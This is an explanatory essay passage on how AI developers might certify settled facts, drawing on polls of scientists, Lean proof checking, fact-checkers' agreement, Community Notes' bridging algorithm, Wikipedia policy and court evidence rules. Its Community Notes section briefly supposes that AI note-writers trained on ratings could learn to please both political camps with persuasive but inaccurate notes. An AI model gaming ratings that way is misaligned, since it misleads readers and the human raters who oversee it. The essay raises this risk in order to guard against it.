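The philosopher Boaz Miller gives three conditions under which shared knowledge is the best explanation for agreement among experts. The experts must mean the same thing by their terms and apply the same standards of evidence, since otherwise they may only appear to agree. The evidence must come from several methods that don't have the same weaknesses. And the experts must differ in ways that matter, such as their employers, politics and backgrounds, so that no common interest can explain their agreement.

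A developer can check these conditions without polling scientists. Thermometers, satellites, ocean buoys and shrinking glaciers all show that the planet is warming, and scientists from rival governments accept it. By contrast, if every specialist in a small field relies on a single dataset from one manufacturer, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the dataset itself.

### A poll of 20,085 scientists

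Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* that polls have an advantage over literature counts. The exact statement a researcher wants to test may not appear in any paper, and papers written over several years don't show what scientists think today. In June 2023 the group asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to a single statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that COVID-19 "is caused by a ..." Most got the email from a colleague at their own institution, and answering took about ten seconds. Within four weeks 6,807 (33.9 percent) had replied, compared with response rates of 7 to 25 percent in the other surveys the group cites.

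The researchers chose a dull fact that hardly any scientist disputes, to see what a solid consensus looks like with this method. They expected strong agreement and got 93.2 percent, which was below the 95 percent threshold.

Sampling error doesn't explain the shortfall. The standard error is √(0.932 × 0.068 / 6,807), or about 0.3 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.6 points. The result is 1.8 points below the bar, or roughly six standard errors.

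People who didn't answer could matter much more. Halfway through the survey, after 4,505 replies, agreement stood at 95.2 percent, so the claim would have passed if the survey had closed then. The final figure was 93.2 percent, which means that only about 89 percent of the later respondents agreed. If the 13,278 scientists who never replied resembled the late respondents, agreement in the whole group would be about 91 percent. For the whole group to reach 95 percent, about 96 percent of the nonrespondents would have to agree. We can't tell from the survey which of these cases is closer to the truth.

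Lack of expertise seems to have made little difference, since 93.5 percent of the physicists agreed. That may hold only for famous questions. A physicist's vote would be much weaker evidence on an obscure point about viruses. Health scientists, whose field was closest to the subject, were the least likely to reply, at 28 percent, compared with 38 percent for physicists.

Wording was probably the main reason scientists withheld agreement. In Argentina, only 78 percent of the scientists at CONICET, the national research council, agreed. Six months later, the researchers asked CONICET scientists again, using a Spanish sentence meaning "Scientific evidence shows us that COVID-19 is caused by a virus," and 142 out of 143 agreed. Scientists who are wary of the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" may have no doubts about the virus. One participant objected to the word "caused" because a virus triggers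 COVID-19 but lifestyle and other illnesses contribute. An earlier pilot at Durham University failed completely because of its wording. According to Coda Story, Vickers had asked colleagues whether colors exist in the external world, and they argued about what the question meant.

Neither version of the COVID-19 statement used the phrase in Vickers's criterion, "established scientific fact." The criterion is also meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so a true claim that falls short doesn't refute it. The result does make the rule hard to use. If the viral cause of COVID-19 can fail, a register that required 95 percent in a poll like this one would leave out a great many plain facts. (Vickers put the same statement to an audience of philosophers of science, and over 95 percent of them agreed.)

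Vickers and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare new results with this baseline instead of a fixed cutoff. A poll on climate change with the same "beyond reasonable doubt" clause would need about 93 percent agreement, not 95 or 97, to count as a solid consensus. Researchers must score the new poll the same way as the baseline, because the group could get four different agreement figures from one set of answers, depending on whether they dropped neutral votes and whether they counted "strongly agree" twice.

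But one baseline isn't enough. In February 2024 Vickers asked 1,176 astrobiologists whether extraterrestrial life, at least of a basic kind, is likely to exist somewhere in the universe. About 45 percent replied, and 86.5 percent of those agreed. Nobody has found any such life, yet the figure is less than seven points below the one for the cause of COVID-19. The two results don't conflict, because the astrobiologists agreed only that such life is likely, which is a weaker claim. But they show that a percentage means little without the exact statement it refers to. A developer who commissioned polls would want to include control statements, some plainly true and some plainly open, worded the same way and put to the same respondents.

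The network has since grown to 80 institutions and about 50,000 scientists. Linköping University (2025), a participant, reported in January that the organizers were still looking for money to make it permanent.

Some philosophers object to polling scientists. James Ladyman told Coda Story that science reaches consensus through conferences, meetings and journals, and that a scientific institution wanting to take a position appoints a subcommittee to write a report instead of polling its members. He is right that a report, unlike a poll, can weigh evidence. But Beatty's radiation panel is the kind of body Ladyman describes, and an anonymous poll of its members would have exposed the disagreement that their report concealed. For very important claims, a developer could start with the report and use a poll to check that its unanimity is real.

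### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, agreement among experts used to be the only test of a proof, and it sometimes failed to settle whether the proof was correct. Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, recalls in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of proof, that the referees of a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres said they were only 99 percent certain. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, a statement about whole numbers, passed peer review and was published in 2021, but most mathematicians still don't accept it.

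A proof checker replaces the referee's reading with a mechanical test. In Lean, the most prominent proof checker, mathematicians write code for the definitions, the statement of the theorem, and a proof made of very small steps. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the theorems already proved. If a single step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. This catches slips that people miss. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and a sign error has since led to the retraction of three that came without Lean code.

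The kernel certifies that the statement, as written in code, follows from the definitions and axioms, but not that the code means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The code states that for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous, because the easier theorem may have a valid proof.

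Buzzard looked at 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code states a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main theorem, but a developer who entered every theorem with a Lean file as settled would have been wrong about what the code certified in roughly one in eight cases.

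Checking the statement takes less time when a trusted version already exists. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui recounts that within a day volunteers had rebuilt the proof on their own computers, several independent checkers had accepted it, and the organizations behind Lean and its library Mathlib had certified both the proof and the statement. They could move quickly because Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that other people had written years earlier.

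Quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, took longer. In October OpenAI presented a computer-checked proof that the theory exists as a mathematical object, and a committee of five outside experts began assessing it. On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reported that they were comparing its definitions and problem statements with those physicists and mathematicians normally use. In a statement on 25 November, they explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced.

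The committee found two problems that no proof-checking kernel could have detected. First, the formal theorem that OpenAI initially offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Second, OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction depends.

The committee had held back the material while it worked, which annoyed many mathematicians and physicists. It still thinks a short hold is useful, but it now says that the group applying such a policy shouldn't set it. Until physicists have discussed the matter openly, it will immediately release whatever it receives, marked as unassessed. A developer's claim records also need to show whether a proof has been assessed, so that a model doesn't treat it as certified just because it is public.

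Some statements are too long for anyone to check comfortably. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. To understand what the theorem states, a reader has to work through about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. When Buzzard wrote about the proof on Xena on 12 November, he hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that the proof worked, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This argument is sensible but probabilistic, and the kernel doesn't guarantee that the definitions are right.

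People also have to trust the software. Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could let it accept a false proof, which is why the Riemann checkers ran several independently written kernels. When somebody might cheat, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person writes the statement separately, and the tool rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. An AI developer could divide the work the same way, with mathematicians writing the statement and a model supplying the proof.

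A computer can certify a theorem without verifying the proof in the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and finds that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one written in ordinary language. A model can still state the certified theorem without hedging, but it shouldn't tell a student that a computer has verified the ordinary-language proof.

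The theorem is about the Navier–Stokes equations and doesn't settle anything about actual water. It shows that solutions of the equations can reach infinite speed, which no real fluid does. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but water consists of molecules, so they stop describing it well long before the speed becomes infinite. Experiments have to determine how well the equations describe a given flow, and the claim that they describe it well would need its own entry and its own certifier.

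## Using fact-checkers, Community Notes and Wikipedia

Proof checkers and polls of scientists don't cover most of the factual questions people ask chatbots about the news. No academy of sciences will report on whether members of Congress gave themselves a 21 percent pay raise. Journalists and volunteers do check such claims, often within days, and publish their reasons. Many of their verdicts use a word like "true" or "false," which makes them look like ready-made training labels.

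### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

Fact-checking organizations examine statements by politicians and other claims that have spread widely. Many of them have signed a code run by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which belongs to the Poynter Institute, a US journalism nonprofit. The code's five commitments, listed in the IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, are nonpartisanship and openness about sources, funding, methods and corrections. Organizations can't join if a state or political party controls their editorial work.

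The network breaks the commitments down into 31 criteria. A signatory has to check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists. It should use primary sources where it can, present the evidence for and against the claim, and give enough detail for a reader to repeat the work. An independent organization must also name every funder that supplies 5 percent or more of its revenue.

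An outside assessor who knows journalism in the applicant's country judges the application against these criteria, and the network's advisory board reviews the assessment for consistency. The network publishes both the application and the assessor's recommendations (Poynter, 2018). In *The Journal.ie*, the International Fact-Checking Network's assessment of an Irish news site, the assessor first marked the site "partially compliant" on one criterion, then changed this to compliant after the site revised the relevant section. To keep their status, signatories file an annual report, which an external assessor also reviews.

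The code makes errors easier for outsiders to find and requires signatories to correct them, so membership is a reason to trust a fact-checker's process. Developers who want an error rate need another source, because none of the 31 criteria measures how often a fact-checker's verdicts are right.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) describes the different ways four US fact-checking organizations choose claims. PolitiFact asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, seems misleading, matters, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder whether it is true. The Washington Post's Fact Checker relied heavily on tips from readers, though for Donald Trump's first term it tried to catalog every false or misleading statement. Snopes follows its readers' interests, which often have nothing to do with politics. FactCheck.org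 looks for claims of national significance and usually stops work on a claim that appears to be true.

The rating scales differ too. PolitiFact has six grades, from "true" through "half true" to "pants on fire." The last two, "false" and "pants on fire," both mean a statement is inaccurate, but "pants on fire" also means it is ridiculous. The Post awarded one Pinocchio for shading the facts and up to four for "whoppers." Snopes has five grades from true to false, plus labels such as "miscaptioned," "satire" and "unproven." Poynter (2017) calls assigning a rating an editorial method, not a scientific one, and quotes Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, comparing ratings to those critics give movies and restaurants.

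Only ratings at the ends of these scales can be converted into settled claims. If PolitiFact rates a precise statement "false," a developer can enter its negation in the register. "Half true" usually means that the statement is partly accurate but omits something important, so neither the statement nor its negation belongs there. The developer would have to read the article and split the statement into parts. "Unproven" means that the evidence doesn't establish the statement, which is different from finding it false, so a model shouldn't treat the two ratings as equivalent.

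### How often fact-checkers agree

If two organizations check the same claim separately and reach the same verdict, that is some evidence that both are right. Researchers have measured this agreement several times, with very different results, mostly because they counted agreement differently.

Michelle Amazeen compared fact checks of television ads from the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns and found that the checkers were highly consistent. She counted a claim as inaccurate whether it was rated "mostly true" or "pants on fire." She told Poynter that her earlier work had shown little correspondence between the scales of PolitiFact and the Post.

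Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, kept the degrees of truth in the ratings. She collected 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the Post about the 2016 presidential candidates, and two raters found 77 claims that both had checked. Lim puts the overlap at one in ten statements, but the 77 claims are 24 percent of the Post's articles and under 7 percent of PolitiFact's. The two organizations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, and much less in the middle of the scale. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Fact checking*, they gave 49 of the 77 claims the same rating and another 22 a close one. Agreement is therefore 64 percent if only identical ratings count, and 92 percent if close ones are included.

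An earlier version of the study sounded more alarming. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 and calls this much too low for social science. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Suppose two checkers each rate 80 percent of claims false. If they assigned their ratings at random, they would still agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 85 percent, kappa is 0.17/0.32, or about 0.53. The same pair of checkers can therefore look reliable or unreliable, depending on which figure a researcher reports.

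In the early version, Lim also wrote that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite ratings." Poynter looked at the underlying table and found no claim that one organization had rated true and the other false. Lim had cut each scale in half, so neighboring grades on either side of the cut counted as opposites. In four cases, for example, PolitiFact said "mostly false" and the Post gave two Pinocchios. Poynter owned PolitiFact when it published this defense, but anyone can check its finding against the table.

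Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to match 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between 2016 and August 2022. Of the 749 Snopes claims with a PolitiFact counterpart, 521 (69.6 percent) had identical ratings. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs. They attributed 98 of the differences to Snopes's more detailed rating scale, 59 to a difference in focus, 57 to claims that were similar but not the same, and 13 to timing, and they found one contradiction.

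One in 749 understates how often Snopes and PolitiFact disagree. The 57 mismatched pairs shouldn't count as agreement or disagreement, which leaves 692. Some of the 59 differences in focus are also disagreements about the verdict. Snopes rated the claim about a congressional pay raise "false" because salaries hadn't changed since 2009, while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because office budgets had gone up. If all 59 count as disagreements along with the one contradiction, the two organizations agreed on about 91 percent of the claims they shared. That would be a more cautious figure for a developer to use.

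The one contradiction was over the meaning of the word "anyone." Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both rated the claim that Carson said illegal immigrants caught voting should be stripped of citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to immigrants and rated the claim "mostly true," while PolitiFact took it to include any American and rated the claim "mostly false." Evans and colleagues suggest settling a statement's meaning before judging its truth, which would have removed the dispute.

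Markowitz and colleagues compared PolitiFact's ratings of 513 misleading or false statements by Trump with the Post's database, which included 77.4 percent of them. The severity ratings correlated only moderately, at 0.45, but the researchers report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were false. They could hardly have found disagreement, because the database contained only statements the Post considered false or misleading, so any that PolitiFact rated false but the Post judged true would have been missing. Two of their other comparisons are more informative. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the Post's database. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about the truth of those statements.

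These studies suggest that fact-checkers rarely contradict each other about whether a precise claim is true, but often differ about how misleading a vague one is. This suits a register of settled claims, which needs only verdicts on whether precise claims are true. But agreement is weaker evidence when one checker has read the other's work. In April 2021 Snopes rated "unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it "false" and cited Snopes. Nobody has counted how often this happens, so the studies don't show how much of the agreement comes from separate research.

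### The claims that fact-checkers leave out

Fact-checkers look for claims that sound doubtful and have little reason to check obvious ones, such as that Paris is in France. Lee and colleagues found that 10.95 percent of PolitiFact's verdicts were "true" or "mostly true," compared with 28.65 percent at Snopes. Neither figure measures how often politicians or internet users tell the truth.

This could badly mislead a model trained on the archives. Suppose a developer uses PolitiFact's verdicts to teach a model how likely a claim is to be true. The model is then given a new claim, with supporting evidence that is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Starting from the archive's 11 percent, the model would put the probability at about 55 percent. If the claim came from a reference book in which 95 percent of statements are true, the correct probability would be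 about 99.5 percent. The model would therefore treat many plain facts as uncertain. A developer can avoid this by using each verdict only for the claim it addresses and taking ordinary truths from other sources.

The archives also have gaps that follow the fact-checkers' budgets and interests. Morgan Marietta and colleagues compared three US organizations on disputed political topics in 2015. All three agreed that climate change exists, but they disagreed about the national debt, and only PolitiFact had examined the influence of racism. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, a review of fact-checking in the 2022 US elections, found that the established organizations hadn't kept up with the size of the political system. If no fact-checker has disputed a claim, a developer still can't infer that it is true, or even uncontroversial.

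These gaps have been growing since January 2025, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced the end of its US fact-checking program. Meta had paid fact-checkers to review posts and had accepted only IFCN signatories (Poynter, 2018). The program continued outside the United States. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counts 10 fact-checking projects that started in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped, leaving 437 active worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. The Post dropped its Fact Checker column after its longtime author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout. One of the two organizations in Lim's study therefore no longer issues verdicts, and its record of agreement with PolitiFact is not evidence about any replacement.

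The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organizations, just over three-quarters of its signatories. About 76 percent described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Meta's program still supplied 34.3 percent of the average organization's revenue, down from 45.5 percent a year earlier. Coverage shrank in every subject. The share of organizations that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2 to 55.5 percent, and the share that checked historical claims fell from 59.9 to 40.1 percent. Both subjects have many settled facts, so a developer loses some of the verdicts it could most readily use.

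Fact checks can also repeat mistakes made by AI models. In the survey, more than half of the organizations had built AI tools into their work, and 77.4 percent used AI for research or gathering information. If a fact-checker relies on a chatbot's wrong answer and the developer then trains on the fact check, the model is trained on its own mistake, now published as a journalist's finding. The code's requirement to name sources helps, because a developer can check whether the article rests on documents that exist independently of any model. Few developers seem to have formal arrangements to do this, since only 2.9 percent of the organizations had an agreement with an AI company.

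### How Community Notes decides what to show

Meta replaced its US fact-checkers with a version of Community Notes, a system that Twitter, now X, launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it well. X has published its method, and Meta initially used X's code.

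A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide every note. The *bridging algorithm* avoids this by estimating how much of a note's support comes from raters' viewpoints. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, as

*r*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ.

Here μ is the average level of all ratings. The rater's intercept, *i*ᵤ, is high for people who like most notes. The factors *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note's intercept, *i*ₙ, is the approval that these other terms don't explain. In the basic version, X shows a note if its intercept is at least about 0.40.

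The algorithm starts with arbitrary values, without labels for who is on the left or the right, and adjusts them until its predictions come close to the actual ratings. People who tend to like the same notes therefore end up with similar factors. The algorithm also penalizes large values, with a heavier penalty on intercepts than on factors. As a result, it attributes approval to shared viewpoints where it can, and gives a note a high intercept only when viewpoints can't explain the note's ratings.

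Suppose there are 100 raters, 90 on the left with a factor of −1 and 10 on the right with a factor of +1. Suppose also that μ is 0.3 and the rater intercepts are zero. If we ignore the penalties, a note's intercept is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.3.

| Note | Left's average | Right's average | Average of all 100 | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
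| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.55 | Yes |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.93 | −0.35 | 0.35 | No |

Note A has the support of 90 percent of the raters but fails because the formula attributes its ratings to viewpoint. The left's rating of 1 is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5, and the right's rating of 0 is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5. Note B has a slightly lower average than Note A and passes. Note C has the highest average of the three but also fails, even though it may well be a correct statement about vaccines that many people on the right dislike.

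The Community Notes formula does not take evidence into account directly. A note appears when raters with different outlooks find it helpful, and they presumably consider accuracy when they decide. But the formula could still approve a false note that flatters both sides or reject a true one that offends either side. Raters also judge the note as a whole, in the context of one post, so a note with three factual statements may appear when they have checked only one of them.

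### How well Community Notes performs

The Community Notes that reach the public seem to be quite accurate, at least on subjects where good sources are easy to find. In a 2024 study, Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues judged 97.5 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. A developer shouldn't assume the same rate for notes about a war or an election, where reliable sources may not exist yet.

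*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) suggests that ordinary people can do this work. In its experiment, 1,128 Americans rated 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged, seeing only the headlines and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched and rated the same articles. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched one another. But the researchers assembled those crowds themselves, whereas volunteers on X choose which posts to annotate and which notes to rate, so the result doesn't show how those volunteers behave.

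Community Notes do much worse on coverage than on accuracy. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent of the Instagram posts carried a note, compared with 20.5 percent on X. Posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York. Meta says its notes appear on twice as many posts per day as its US fact-checks did, and that its program is still new. Both sets of figures can be right, since volunteers may be correcting different posts from the fact-checkers. Mantzarlis once directed the IFCN and is hardly neutral about its replacement, but others could easily repeat his comparison.

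Volunteers wrote some of the missing notes, but these never got enough support to be shown. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued, studied 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election on which volunteers had proposed notes. On 209 of them, X wasn't showing an accurate note to all users. This is the expected result on a divisive subject, as the example of Note C illustrates, and it means a developer can learn nothing from the absence of a note.

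Notes also tend to arrive late. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found in 2025 that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no clear evidence that introducing the system had reduced engagement with misleading posts overall, probably because most notes came after the posts had already spread. A delay of a day or two matters little for training, which happens every few months, but it matters more for a model that searches the web while it answers.

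X has let AI programs propose notes since 2025, but only people rate them. Haiwen Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed this arrangement to cover more posts, and warned that AI writers might produce persuasive but inaccurate notes. The risk grows if the programs learn from the ratings, because they would learn to please both camps, and a calm tone may do that as well as a correct fact. Human raters would be the only safeguard, and a large number of drafts could leave them less time for each. A developer using notes as labels should record whether a person or a program wrote each one, and avoid training a model on notes it drafted.

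The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that in September Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, as a step toward ending its fact-checking program there. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes are not an adequate substitute, partly because they often rely on fact-checkers' articles. If the board is right, closing the program would also remove some of the sources that make notes accurate.

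Community Notes is useful mainly as a source of labels for specific rumors that have gone viral. Because the correction in a displayed note has support across a political divide, the note is good evidence that stating the correction flatly won't look partisan. A developer still has to extract a single claim from the note and check it against the linked source.

### What Wikipedia's rules certify

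Wikipedia covers far more ordinary facts than either system, and its editors constantly have to decide, as an AI developer does, whether to state a claim as fact. They can write "The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old" or "Geologist X believes that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old." Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, they should state uncontested facts without attribution, and attribute opinions and seriously contested assertions to the people who hold them.

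Wikipedia editors aren't supposed to decide what is true by their own research. Under the *verifiability* policy, readers must be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable published source. Editors must cite a source for quotations and for any statement that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge, and they should immediately remove unsourced contentious claims about living people. A separate rule against original research forbids combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them contains.

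Under the *due weight* rule, editors should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, regardless of how popular it is with the public or with editors. An article about the Earth therefore needn't discuss modern belief in a flat Earth, though that belief can have its own article. This rule is clearer than OpenAI's instruction to weigh both acceptance and evidence, because it uses a single measure, prominence in reliable sources.

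Much then depends on which sources count as reliable, which Wikipedia's editors discuss on a public noticeboard. They also keep a list of frequently discussed sources, with a summary of the discussions about each. The ratings run from "generally reliable" through "no consensus" to "generally unreliable" and "deprecated." Editors should normally not cite a deprecated source at all, and in 2017 they decided to treat the British newspaper the *Daily Mail* this way. Reliability also depends on the claim, so a newspaper that is good on politics may be a poor source on drugs. For medical statements, editors prefer reviews of the research and official guidelines to single studies.

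When editors disagree about an article, they are expected to discuss it on the article's talk page. If that fails, they can ask an outside editor for a third opinion, take the question to a noticeboard, or open a *request for comment*, a discussion open to the whole community that usually runs for about 30 days. An experienced editor who wasn't involved then summarizes the outcome and closes the discussion. Closers are supposed to weigh arguments by how well they fit Wikipedia's policies rather than count votes, so two editors with good sources can prevail over ten who offer only personal conviction. No one on Wikipedia has the job of ruling that a statement is true. The elected Arbitration Committee judges editors' conduct and generally leaves disputes about content to these discussions.

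In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's account of what had inspired his novel *The Human Stain*. Roth said an administrator told him that the site required secondary sources, even though he had written the book. He then published an open letter in *The New Yorker*. Wikipedia could now cite his explanation because it had been published, although the facts about his inspiration had not changed.

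Errors in the sources can therefore become errors in Wikipedia, and sometimes the sources took the error from Wikipedia in the first place. In 2009 somebody added a false first name, Wilhelm, to the many real ones in the German Wikipedia's article on Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, a politician who had just become economics minister. Several news outlets copied it, and their articles then seemed to confirm the name. AI makes this more likely, because a journalist may now get the mistake from a chatbot trained on Wikipedia. A developer can guard against it by tracing a claim's citations back to a source published before the claim appeared in Wikipedia.

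In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare science articles in Wikipedia and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found about four errors in the average Wikipedia article and three in the average *Britannica* article. *Britannica* strongly disputed the method. The result is old, and it doesn't give the error rate per sentence that a developer would need.

An average would hide large differences between articles. Thousands of people may have read and argued over a sentence in the article on evolution, while few may have looked at one in an article about a minor deity. A hoax entry on an invented Australian god, Jar'Edo Wens, lasted for almost ten years. Wikipedia keeps every version of every article, so a developer can measure how long a sentence has stood, how many people have edited the text around it, and whether anyone has disputed it on the talk page. A direct, sourced statement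 that has survived years of attention in a busy article would be a strong candidate for a settled claim, but the same statement in a neglected article would only be a starting point for further checking.

Wikipedia is probably the most useful of the three sources for most everyday facts. It includes ordinary truths that fact-checkers ignore, and its editors have sorted many statements into those to assert as fact and those to attribute to a source. A claim that Wikipedia states as fact is one that reliable sources also state and don't seriously dispute. Where reliable sources could all be wrong together, as with a new medical finding that depends on one study, a developer should consult the scientific bodies and reports that Wikipedia would cite.

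### Why use several certifiers

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophical paper about AI and misinformation, argues against deferring to any single certifier, even the best one. A system's designers can know that its list of false claims is correct only if they know that the process behind the list is reliable, and they can know that the process is reliable only if they know that the claims on the list are false. Unless they can establish one of these independently, their reasoning is circular.

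According to the paper, deferring to scientific consensus still requires somebody to choose which consensus counts. Vickers's future-proof facts may be safe, but they are few and mostly apolitical, so a system that gets them right could still be unreliable on contested questions. Free debate is also fallible, because a persuasive minority can convince a majority of a falsehood. The paper therefore favors *knowledge intermediaries*, such as newspapers, podcasts and civic groups, which carry information from experts to the public and criticize one another. Citizens can't evaluate a vaccine trial themselves, but they may reasonably trust a claim more after intermediaries who share their concerns have tried to refute it. On this view, AI should be one of many intermediaries, open to the same criticism.

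The argument faces a difficulty that the paper calls the *symmetry problem*. A bad intermediary can imitate whatever a good one does to earn trust. An unreliable podcaster, for example, can cite studies, publish corrections and attack rivals. The paper argues that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending to have one is worse than admitting this. That goes too far for factual claims. Developers can test an intermediary on cases that events or measurements have since settled, such as an election count or the position of a continent. An intermediary that often fails those tests deserves less trust on other cases. The symmetry problem is serious mainly where no such test exists.

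Much of the paper's criticism also concerns AI systems that delete or demote other people's speech. A model that answers "no" doesn't stop anyone from disagreeing. But if hundreds of millions of people ask the same few models, a developer's register could have much of the influence of a central arbiter, and the case for drawing on several certifiers applies to the register too.

The benefit of using several certifiers depends on how independent they are. Suppose two of them each get 5 percent of true-or-false claims wrong. If their errors are independent, they will agree on about 90 percent of claims, and only about 0.3 percent of their shared verdicts will be wrong. If one copies the other, they will agree on every claim, and 5 percent of their shared verdicts will be wrong. Fact-checkers, Community Notes and Wikipedia fall between these extremes. Notes cite fact-checkers, Wikipedia's editors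 rate several fact-checkers as generally reliable sources, and fact-checkers cite each other. Before counting three verdicts as three pieces of evidence, a developer should trace each to the documents it relies on. If all three rely on the same Snopes article, the claim record should list one certifier.

When certifiers working independently reach opposite verdicts, the developer should first check whether they judged the same claim, because apparent conflicts in the Snopes and PolitiFact pairs often came from differences in wording. If the conflict is real, the claim isn't settled, and the model's answer can include each organization's verdict and the evidence for it.

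## What court rules of evidence can and cannot certify

Courts also decide disputed questions of fact, including some that people ask chatbots, such as whether vaccines cause autism. How much a developer can infer from a ruling depends on what the court did. When a judge *admits* evidence, the jury may hear it. When a judge or jury *finds* a fact, that settles it for that one case. When a judge takes *judicial notice* of a fact, the court accepts it without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. Only judicial notice resembles declaring a claim settled in general, and judges use it mostly for simple facts, such as which day of the week a date fell on.

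### Letting a jury hear an expert

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), James Frye appealed a murder conviction in Washington, arguing that the jury should have heard from an expert who had given him an early lie detector test. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the principle behind an expert's opinion must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs." Many American courts adopted this test, and a few states, including New York and Illinois, still use it. In effect, the judge estimates how widely a field accepts a principle without a poll of its members. The estimate depends heavily on who belongs to the field, since people who make their living from lie detectors are likely to accept them.

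The Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* test in federal courts in 1993 with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Under *Daubert*, judges have to assess an expert's reliability themselves. The Court suggested that they ask whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often the method gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. None of these factors is decisive. Most judges have no scientific training, though they can consult a *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*.

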